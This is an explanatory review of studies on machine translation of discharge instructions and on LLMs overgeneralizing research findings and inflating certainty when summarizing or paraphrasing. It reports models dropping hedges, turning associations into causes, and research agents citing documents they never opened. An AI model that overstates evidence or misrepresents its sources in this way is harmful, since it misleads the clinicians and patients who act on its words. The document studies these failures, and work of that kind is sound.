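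The definition of harm also affects the figures. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated emergency instructions into Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracy rates of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate. Yet no more than 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

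These figures are consistent with each other. If errors are independent and 90% of sentences are accurate, a ten-sentence instruction has a 65% chance of containing at least one inaccurate sentence. Most inaccurate sentences are harmless, so the share of dangerous documents is much smaller. A hospital could truthfully describe the same translations as 90% accurate, as containing an error in most documents, or as potentially harmful in 6% of cases.

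Kokorelias and colleagues suggest that the Russian results were worse because clinicians write long, awkward sentences. But all three translations probably started from the same English, and if so, this can't be the whole explanation. Awkward sentences may harm translation quality more in some languages than in others.

Both the content and the style of instructions affect how well they are translated. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) wrote four short instructions based on real ones and translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese using the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Abbreviations caused many of the problems. Google Translate left "PCP" (primary care physician) in English, so a patient might not know whom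 to call. In an instruction about bleeding in pregnancy, it translated "dates" into Albanian as "appointments".

The hospital translators who graded this output also objected when a tool correctly translated the name of a medicine, because the patient would need the English name at the pharmacy.

Wu and colleagues report five potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate and none from ChatGPT-4. But ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations, so its true rate of harmful errors could still be above 20%. One of the 12, in Albanian, left out "fetal" from "fetal heart rate", which the translator noted but did not count as harmful. Only one translator graded each language, and another with a lower threshold for harm might have counted more errors.

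Disagreement among graders is large enough to affect such results. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) recruited six to eight linguists, clinicians and family caregivers for each of six languages. Agreement among their ratings was between 0.50 and 0.61 in five of the languages and 0.77 in Armenian, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of these studies used only one or two graders per language, so different graders could easily have produced a different result.

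No system is best in every language. In *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024), ChatGPT was much better than Google Translate in Spanish but mistranslated 24.2% of Vietnamese sentences, compared with 10.6% for Google Translate. Wu and colleagues found that the two performed equally well in Vietnamese. The two studies used different system versions, texts and graders, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT improved between them.

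Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, found that Google translated 92% of Spanish and 81% of Chinese sentences accurately. People still quote these percentages, but Google has since changed the product, and older figures like these are only of historical interest. Even the recent tests lag behind current models, since the newest model whose discharge instructions people graded in any of them is GPT-4o, released in 2024.

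### Languages with less text to learn from

The quality of GPT-4o's translations can vary widely by language. Brewster and colleagues had it translate 20 real instructions from a children's hospital. Its Armenian translations scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.6 for professional ones, and graders preferred them only 5% of the time. Its Somali translations were also poor. Yet in Bengali, which researchers usually class as underrepresented online, GPT-4o scored 3.6 and the professionals 3.5.

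A lack of training text is the usual explanation for poor translations into a language, and it fits the results for Somali and Armenian. But the Bengali result shows that a hospital cannot predict quality from a language's online presence alone. Differences in grammar and sentence structure probably matter too. GPT-4o's Chinese translations generally scored below the professional ones, even though Chinese text is plentiful.

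Newer models may have narrowed the gap between languages. In 2024, ChatGPT and Google Translate were both clearly weak in Haitian Creole, according to Medical Xpress' *Machine translations similar to professionals for Spanish, Portuguese discharge instructions* (2024). *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLMs from late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2) on 22 leaflets about vaccines and cancer. Each model translated a leaflet into one of eight languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. An automatic measure called LaBSE scored how closely the result matched the original in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tagalog and Haitian Creole together averaged 0.952, and four languages with far more text online averaged 0.948, a difference that was not statistically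 significant.

This is encouraging but is weak evidence about harmful errors. Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 after the models translated them back into English, while Claude's own translations scored 0.987. Claude is unlikely to have been that much more accurate than the professionals. More plausibly, literal translations return to their original wording more easily than natural ones. Anyaegbuna and colleagues also warn that such measures can miss an invented dose or "take" changed to "do not take". When they compared the models' output directly with professional translations, using the COMET metric, Tagalog and Haitian Creole did score lower than the languages with plenty of text, at 0.837 against 0.879.

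The leaflets were also more polished and easier to translate than a busy doctor's notes. Because they were publicly available, the models may have been trained on them. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the sentences, which did not significantly change scores in 83% of model-language combinations. However, Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%, a possible sign of partial memorization.

Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) found worse results in a wider test, reported in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* They ran 2,100 sentences, many of them medical, through Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several LLMs, including GPT-5.4, in 36 languages. They counted a system as usable in a language if its output overlapped enough with a human translation on two automatic measures, BLEU and chrF++. The charity Translators without Borders had marked about 20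 of the languages as priorities for aid work, and only two of those, Khmer and Lingala, had a usable system for translation from English. The rest, including Somali, were borderline at best.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bansal and colleagues also rate Tagalog as usable, and Anyaegbuna and colleagues did not test Somali or any of the other priority languages. Languages labeled "low-resource" differ widely. The overlap measures are also crude, since a good translation scores lower if it uses different words from the reference. Bansal and colleagues also used small, cheap versions of Gemini and Claude.

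In repeated tests on identical sentences, Google Translate's chrF++ score from Somali into English fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then recovered to 59.4 in 2026. Hospitals translate discharge instructions in the opposite direction, from English, but a hospital that tests a tool once still cannot assume that its quality will last.

Jue, an emergency doctor in Seattle, asked the translation team at Harborview Medical Center to translate machine-translated phrases back into English without seeing the originals (Jue, 2026). The team found nonsense phrases and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, from both ChatGPT and Google Translate. The experiment was small and has no published error rates, but its findings agree with the other Seattle hospital's results for Somali.

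### Compared with no translation

All of these studies compare machine translations with an ideal or professional translation, but many patients get neither. Martos and colleagues note that a professional translation usually takes several days, by which time the patient is at home. Elaine Khoong, who led the 2019 study, argues in UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS* that researchers should compare the risk of a wrong translation with the risk of giving patients instructions in English.

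The figure most often cited for this argument is 8%, from *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The study examined the records of 100 patients at a New England hospital who preferred a language other than English. Only eight had received written discharge instructions in that language, including four of the 20 Spanish speakers, two of the 20 Haitian Creole speakers and one of the 20 Vietnamese speakers.

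Austad and colleagues chose equal numbers from five language groups, so the 8% is neither a national rate nor the hospital's own average, which depends on how many patients speak each language. The discharges also date from 2017 to 2022, before most hospitals had considered LLMs. *Unveiling the gaps*, a study of emergency department discharges, found that 45% of patients who preferred a language other than English did not receive instructions in that language, so Khoong's comparison is realistic.

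The argument for machine translation is strongest in Spanish. If the Seattle figures hold elsewhere, about three in four Spanish documents contain no clinically impactful error, and a patient who cannot read English gets almost nothing from the English sheet. Khoong therefore suggests considering machine translation for low-risk messages from English into Spanish. The argument is much weaker in Somali, where the Seattle tool made a clinically impactful error in nine out of ten sections. A family that follows such a sheet could easily do worse than one that knows it has no instructions it can read.

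Patients given English instructions they can't read at least know there is a problem. In Medical Xpress (2019), Khoong describes a patient with a neck injury who left the emergency department with a cervical collar, not understanding the need to wear it. The patient later came back carrying the collar and the English instructions, and asked what the instructions said. The lack of a translation had left the patient's neck unprotected, but the patient knew to ask. Someone whose translated sheet says "test tube" or omits a medicine may have no reason to.

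Translation cannot fix poor instructions. *Unveiling the gaps* found that 91% of discharge documents for English speakers explained when to seek further help, compared with only 61% of those for patients who preferred another language.

Nobody has shown which choice leaves patients healthier, and Khoong says no study has yet demonstrated an effect of machine translation on the quality of care. Even so, in an American Medical Association survey that Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite, 57% of US physicians already used AI translation or planned to within a year. Federal rules, however, require a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical documents.

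Clinicians also have options besides a machine translation alone or no translation at all. Jue recommends going through the instructions with a telephone or video interpreter while the patient is still in the room. The patient can then ask questions, though the conversation leaves no written translation to reread at home. The 2019 study recommended giving patients the English version along with the machine translation, so that a relative or friend who reads English can compare the two.

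## How summaries of research broaden the findings

Overgeneralization in a summary of research is harder to spot than an error in a translated discharge sheet, which is usually a wrong or missing word that a bilingual reader could point to. Every sentence in the summary may be close to something in the paper, yet a doctor who relies on the summary may give a treatment to patients unlike anyone in the trial.

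### From a trial result to advice

Suppose a trial report says, "Among 240 women aged 50 to 70 with knee arthritis, 58% of those who took the drug for 12 weeks reported less pain, compared with 41% of those who took a placebo." Four small edits, made one after another, turn this sentence into advice for everyone.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| The sample disappears | Of those who took the drug, 58% reported less pain, compared with 41% of those who took a placebo. |
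| The past tense becomes the present | Of those who take the drug, 58% report less pain, compared with 41% of those who take a placebo. |
| The numbers become a generic | The drug reduces pain. |
| The description becomes advice | People in pain should take the drug. |

If a summary leaves out who was in the trial, a 30-year-old man with back pain cannot tell that it included nobody like him. Changing the past tense to the present turns a record of one trial into a prediction about anyone who takes the drug.

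"The drug reduces pain" is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "some" or "58%". A generic can be true despite exceptions. Clelland and Haigh (2025) explain in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that a single caesarean disproves the claim that all women give birth vaginally, but not the same claim without "all". They add that people need very little evidence to accept a generic as true. In the invented trial, 42% of the women who took the drug did not report less pain. The share who did was 17 percentage points higher than in the placebo group, so the drug relieved pain for only about one in six of the women who took it. "The drug reduces pain" is still a defensible generic, but someone who reads only that will probably expect the drug to work.

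The advice goes further still, since it depends on side effects, price and the alternatives, none of which appear in the result.

### The test of ten models

The main evidence on how often LLMs broaden findings when summarizing research comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). The study used 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals. Ten LLMs produced 4,300 summaries of these abstracts, and three of them also produced 600 summaries of full medical articles.

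Two coders classified each abstract, article and summary as "generalized" or "restricted". A text counted as generalized if any statement of its results was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action. The two coders apparently knew which texts came from an LLM. A third researcher, who did not know, coded 100 of the texts and largely agreed with them (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

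Peters and Chin-Yee judged each summary against the original text, not the underlying evidence, so a summary could repeat "the drug reduces pain" without penalty if the researchers had written it themselves. This makes the medical abstracts the more informative half, because only 20 of the 100 already contained a broad conclusion. In the other half 88 did, so the models had few chances to introduce one.

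The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion for each of three requests. Peters and Chin-Yee did not try every request with every model.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original abstracts* | *20* | | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
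| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

In the study's headline result, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages are net increases over the 20 original abstracts that already overgeneralized. The 26% comes from DeepSeek's 46 overgeneralized summaries with a plain request, and the 73% from LLaMA 3.3's 93. With the plain request, DeepSeek broadened 29 abstracts and narrowed three, a pattern too lopsided to be random.

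Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, but the comparison is imperfect because Peters and Chin-Yee used some models through chat websites and others through programming interfaces, with different temperature settings. They found that the Claude models stayed closest to the originals and suggest using them to summarize research, but the statistical evidence for this advice is weaker than it looks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, both about twice the number of broad abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee report that Claude's result did not differ significantly from the abstracts (p = 0.064) and that ChatGPT's did (p = 0.047), although 0.047 misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they had set.

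Mild and serious changes also count the same. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of certain cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is" and kept the rest largely intact, which counted as an overgeneralization. So did LLaMA 3.3's summary of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people. The abstract had concluded that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks, without affecting body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", with no dose, time limit or comparison, and a doctor could act very differently on that sentence than on the abstract's conclusion.

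An abstract about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns an association into a cause, which is a more serious error. The women with healthier habits may have differed in other ways that protected them.

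A summary that matches a paper's abstract can still be too broad for the study. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an LLM to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than the discussion sections of the same papers. The ratings came from a single model, but they suggest that abstracts are a lenient standard for judging summaries.

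### How human summaries compare

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the LLM summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds that an LLM summary contained one were 4.85 times the odds for an expert summary (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

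Peters and Chin-Yee write in their abstract that LLM summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations, but this figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which is different from how many times as common they were. If 30 of 100 human summaries contained a broad conclusion, the same ratio would imply about 68 of 100 LLM summaries did, a little over twice as many. Human writers also leave out details of the sample. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) repeat the phrase as a comparison of LLM summaries with human ones, without mentioning that it rests on three models and one publication.

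The comparison covered three models, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out Claude, which had done best on the abstracts. *Journal Watch* is also a demanding benchmark because its writers are specialists writing for other doctors. University press officers, who have reasons to make their colleagues' research sound important, might have done no better than the models.

### Asking for accuracy

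Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to be accurate made broad conclusions more likely. When the request included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times those with the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its count fell from 31 to 24. Asking the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

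Nobody knows why the request for accuracy backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the effect resembles what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant and end up thinking of it. The request may instead have produced longer summaries, with more sentences in which a present-tense verb could appear, and one such verb was enough for a summary to count as broadening the findings. The models may also have treated "inaccuracies" as meaning wrong facts and numbers, which a sentence like "The drug reduces pain" doesn't contain.

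### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on 2026 models. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the rates they found should not be applied to the systems people use now.

The closest recent evidence is Singha Roy and colleagues' study from October 2026, which examined a harder task than summarizing one paper. They had seven AI systems research a question and write a report with citations. An LLM then extracted each report's main conclusions, and two AI agents searched the cited documents, one for evidence that supported each conclusion and the other for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An LLM then scored each conclusion from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning that it was materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

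On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 29% from GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 or more, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. This reverses Claude's advantage over OpenAI's models in the older test, which may be due to the newer models or to the different task. The percentages are rough, because when a human annotator rescored a sample of conclusions, only 62% of those that the judge had given a 3 or more got such a score again.

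Many of the agents' errors may have occurred because the agents had not read the papers. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, too short to include many of a study's limits. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents, along with instructions to fit their claims to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced overstatement nearly as much. This result is more encouraging than the earlier one about accuracy requests, and it suggests giving a model the whole paper instead of asking what the paper found.

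Models can broaden findings even when they have the evidence. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the registry records of 200 clinical trials, including the results, and told them to use nothing else. Claims that went beyond the trial data were still the most common fault. That category averaged 1.55 on a scale where 3 is fully faithful, compared with 2.29 for factual accuracy, the next-worst category. One annotator scored only 51 pairs of outputs, so this is weak evidence about how the models compare or how often they fail.

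### Do readers supply the missing limits?

All of these counts assume that a broader sentence misleads someone, which is disputable. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A cardiologist who reads "statins reduce cardiovascular events" knows that statins do not help every patient and that the evidence comes from particular trials. If readers supply such limits themselves, a generic sentence like this is only shorthand. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics can make science easier to follow. Summaries also have to omit some limits to stay short.

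Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how people read these sentences. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge such as "might". They showed these to 192 laypeople (people with no more than an undergraduate degree) and 240 experts with higher degrees, who rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

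Experts distinguished generics such as "statins reduce" from past-tense sentences such as "statins reduced" more sharply than laypeople did, which suggests they don't treat generics as shorthand. When a generic became a past-tense sentence, psychologists' ratings fell by 0.49 points more than laypeople's did, and biomedical researchers' fell by 0.24 points more. Both groups of specialists also rated the generics as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 points among psychologists and 0.48 among biomedical researchers.

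So the shorthand defence fails for laypeople, the readers most likely to need a summary. It may also fail for experts reading outside their field. Scientists and other graduates from unrelated disciplines did not differ significantly from laypeople in how broadly they read the generics, though each of these groups had only about 20 members.

The same experiment also weakens part of the case against the models, because laypeople read past-tense findings almost as broadly as generics. Clelland and Haigh similarly found that readers rated generic health headlines as slightly more generalizable than headlines with "some", but no more generalizable than headlines in the past tense. Many of the tense changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted may therefore make little difference to lay readers. Their proposal that developers make chatbots summarize results in the past tense would probably not help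 these readers much either. Specifying who was studied, or writing "some patients", seems more likely to help.

The ratings differed only modestly, by half a point or less, and participants saw single sentences without the surrounding article. Their ratings may partly reflect how broad a sentence sounded, whether or not they believed it. The sentences also varied in kind, and one, about parents who ignore their children because of their phones, is closer to a definition of "phubbing" than to a finding.

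Peters and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. Both models rated the generics as applying even more widely than laypeople did. They also rated them as more credible, by a full point in ChatGPT-5's case. When asked how best to word a statistically significant finding with a medium effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 26 of 50 trials. Only 6% of the people who expressed a preference chose it, while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". These answers do not reveal what a model believes, but they are consistent with its tendency to write generics. A lay reader of a chatbot's summary may therefore get a broader claim than the paper makes and then interpret it more broadly than a specialist would.

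### Against ten headache specialists

A precise summary can still be of little use to a doctor, so specialists' overall judgments matter too. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) had ten specialists each answer one clinical question in 200 to 300 words with references. Three LLMs (a version of Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) answered the same questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. Each specialist then assessed all four answers to five questions other than their own, without knowing who or what had written them.

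| Average score out of 10 | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Assessors chose the specialists' own answer as their favourite in 26 of 50 assessments, about twice as often as chance would predict with four answers to choose from. They identified the human answer 64% of the time. Yet Sonnet's scores did not differ significantly from the specialists' in any category, and its correctness score was almost identical. The difference in usefulness came closest to significance (p = 0.057).

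This study does not contradict Peters and Chin-Yee, because it did not measure overgeneralization. Assessors deducted points for fabricated content, misinterpretation and false citations. They could easily have missed the omission of an age range or length of treatment in an otherwise correct text. Their comments are more relevant to overgeneralization. They valued dosing details and judgments about the state of the evidence, such as a warning that it was too early for a definite conclusion. Some also objected to summaries that borrowed too heavily from abstracts.

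The comparison used ten questions from one specialty and AI answers from early 2025, so its results may not apply to other fields or to current models. Another paper, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, compared summaries of expert guidance on rehabilitation after knee meniscus injuries and found the result stated in its title. The two results are compatible because condensing a single agreed document is easier than weighing up a body of research.

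### When readers prefer the less precise text

Readers from outside a field often can't tell, as specialists can, when a summary leaves out a detail such as a dose, and they may prefer the less complete version. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, had GPT-4o-mini simplify expert-written summaries of computer science papers. Readers with a background in other sciences or engineering then compared the two versions. They found the simplified text easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons and simpler in 70. When comparing naturalness, they most often saw no difference.

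Im and Färber give examples of lost precision but do not count how often it happened. In one summary, a system for checking translations used an "arbitrary threshold" to separate good output from bad. The simplified version changed this to "a chosen limit", so readers can no longer tell that the researchers had no particular reason for choosing it. Another summary reported an F1 score of 86.6%, a measure that combines two kinds of error, and described the result as comparable to an existing system. GPT-4o-mini changed the score to "an accuracy of 86.6%" and added that the model "performed quite well".

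Computer scientists then edited 47 of the summaries, restoring technical terms where they thought the meaning depended on them. The edited versions were harder to read by a standard readability formula, with a US school grade level of 13.0 compared with 12.1 for the GPT-4o-mini versions. Im and Färber did not show the edited versions to the original readers, so it is unclear whether those readers would have minded the extra difficulty.

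These preferences could affect how models write. Developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters favour confident, widely applicable answers over cautious, precise ones. This would help explain why the newer models in their test overgeneralized more, though they did not test this explanation. Im and Färber's readers were not training a model, but ratings like theirs would reward a model for writing "a chosen limit" instead of "arbitrary threshold", because readers who don't know the field can't tell that anything is missing.

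## How rewriting changes the certainty of a claim, once and repeatedly

A summary can report the patients, dose and length of treatment correctly and still mislead a doctor about how sure the researchers were. Writers usually express doubt in a few short words, such as "may", which a rewrite can drop without changing any figures.

### The words that express doubt

Hedges such as "may", "possibly" and "appears to" weaken a claim. Reporting verbs also affect its strength, since "the results suggest" leaves room for another explanation that "the results prove" rules out. Attribution shows whose claim it is. "According to the tenant, the boiler failed in March" records an allegation, but if a summary of a judgment drops "according to the tenant", the sentence reads like a finding by the court.

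In an example from Belem, Wu and colleagues' *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a radiologist noted extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one of the possible explanations. When Qwen3 8B, a small LLM, paraphrased the sentence, it stated COPD as the cause. A clinician who read only the paraphrase might start treating a disease that nobody had diagnosed.

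Certainty distortion also includes making a claim less certain than the original. Changing "the scan shows a fracture" to "the scan may show a fracture" could delay treatment.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c(x) stand for how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source text x and its restatement y, Belem and colleagues define the difference as:

δ(x, y) = c(y) − c(x)

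The rate of certainty distortion (CD) is the share of pairs in which this difference is not zero. It has two parts, increases and decreases:

CD = share of pairs with δ > 0 + share of pairs with δ < 0

If 30 of 100 paraphrases sound more certain than their sources and 15 sound less certain, 45% of the paraphrases change the certainty of the claim, and increases are twice as common as decreases. This percentage doesn't measure the size of each change, so a slightly firmer verb counts as much as a dropped "may".

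Nobody can measure c directly, so Belem and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts without labels showing which was the original. The judge chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", and then compared the same texts again in the opposite order. If the two answers favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

To check the judge, 129 people made the same kind of comparison, covering 240 pairs in total. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical person's answers correlated at 0.34 with the average of everyone else's. The judge is therefore at least as good as one more human annotator, but people often don't agree on the answer.

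An earlier test suggests how much of the measured distortion could be noise. Belem and colleagues gave a preliminary version of the judge 100 pairs designed to match in certainty, and it reported an increase in nine and a decrease in four. It caught 99 of 100 deliberate decreases and 91 of 100 deliberate increases.

### What the models did to single sentences

The main test used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. By design, half of the X-ray sentences expressed uncertainty, so the results do not represent ordinary reports. Five LLMs paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific ones as a *New York Times* journalist would and simplified the X-ray ones.

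| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Average | Increases per decrease (science; X-ray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% | 0.9; 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% | 2.0; 1.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% | 1.5; 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 1.7; 1.5 |
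| Llama 3.3 | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% | 1.0; 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both kinds of text. Llama was the main exception and lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

One paper said its studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. In the news-style rewrites, GPT-5.4-nano kept that phrase, but Claude wrote "Scientists have discovered", and Gemini and Qwen wrote "Researchers have discovered". Plain paraphrasing produced similar errors. An abstract concluded that vitamin D and exercise "would have" positive effects on abdominal fat in a group of elderly women with diabetes, but Claude's paraphrase said the program "significantly reduced" the fat.

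Most of the changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge labeled "clearly" different, distortion in the news-style rewrites fell from between 44% and 75% to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The direction of the bias is better established than its size, because the measured rate of distortion also depends on the instrument. An older classifier, which scores each text separately, found distortion in 29% to 42% of the five models' news-style rewrites and in only 6% to 13% of their X-ray paraphrases.

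The models were most likely to change the certainty of cautious sentences. Belem and colleagues ranked the scientific sentences by certainty and found that every model except GPT-5.4-nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain quarter. The models weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter. Movement toward the middle would not explain this difference. Some is inevitable, because sentences at either extreme have little room to become more extreme, but it would affect both ends about equally.

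Shortening explains part of the bias toward certainty, because hedges are easy to cut. But several models also raised certainty in roughly 45% to 55% of the news-style rewrites whose length was within one word of the original.

Larger models did not reliably do better. In news-style rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7% of sentences, compared with Haiku's 74.8%, but the full GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1%, slightly more than the nano version. GPT-5.4's errors mostly understated certainty. It raised certainty in 15.1% of sentences and so lowered it in the other 31%, which means that not all LLMs tend to overstate certainty. Companies have since released newer models that nobody appears to have tested in this way.

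People usually restate whole documents, so Belem and colleagues also had the five models paraphrase and summarize 500 academic abstracts. Between 15% and 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. This result is the most relevant to someone asking a chatbot about a paper, but it's less reliable because no human annotators checked the version of the judge that compared whole documents. They tested only English texts, none of them legal.

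### How often people do the same

Belem and colleagues cite earlier research as showing that people exaggerate about 30% of scientific findings when reporting them in the media. The original studies support a figure close to this, though they measured different things.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues examined 462 press releases from leading British universities in 2011, along with the related papers and news stories. They graded causal claims on a seven-step scale that included, in ascending order of strength, saying that drinking wine "is associated with", "might increase", "can increase" or "increases" cancer risk. When a study had found only a correlation, 33% of press releases and 39% of news stories made a stronger claim than the paper.

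Journalists had often copied the exaggeration. When the press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), a second study by the same group, found exaggerated causal claims in 21% of press releases from leading journals and 38% of the resulting news stories. The odds that a news story included a caveat about cause were 9.5 times as high when the press release had one. These rates describe 2011 and may have fallen since, because *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports an improvement.

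Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured changes in certainty in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*. People with degrees in relevant subjects rated 800 findings from papers, and the matching sentences from news stories or tweets, on a four-point scale from uncertain to certain. About 33% of the reports were more certain than the paper, in both news and tweets. Certainty changed in 60% of pairs, so about 27% of the reports must have been less certain. The raters agreed only moderately with one another.

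This 33% and the 75% for Gemini's news-style rewrites don't show that AI is more than twice as bad. When Belem and colleagues ran their own judge on human-written news about the same 397 findings, it detected distortion in 23.9% of cases. Human ratings had implied 60% in the collection those pairs come from, which Wührl and colleagues also used. The samples differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from the method, since separate ratings by people who disagree will often differ by chance.

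The fairer comparison is therefore 23.9% for journalists against 44% to 75% for the models. The journalists still did better, but they were writing whole articles and could draw on interviews and press releases, while the models had one sentence and an instruction to make it suitable for a newspaper.

### Restating a restatement

A restatement often becomes the source for another. A hospital's AI tool may summarize a doctor's notes, a second tool may turn that summary into discharge instructions, and a third may translate them. The third tool does not receive the doctor's notes, so it cannot restore a hedge that the first one dropped.

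Belem and colleagues simulated repeated rewriting by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. With scientific sentences, most of the distortion appeared in the first paraphrase and then leveled off. With X-ray sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude 4.5 Haiku had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain barely changed. In one sentence, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs), "could be" became "may be present" and then "are present".

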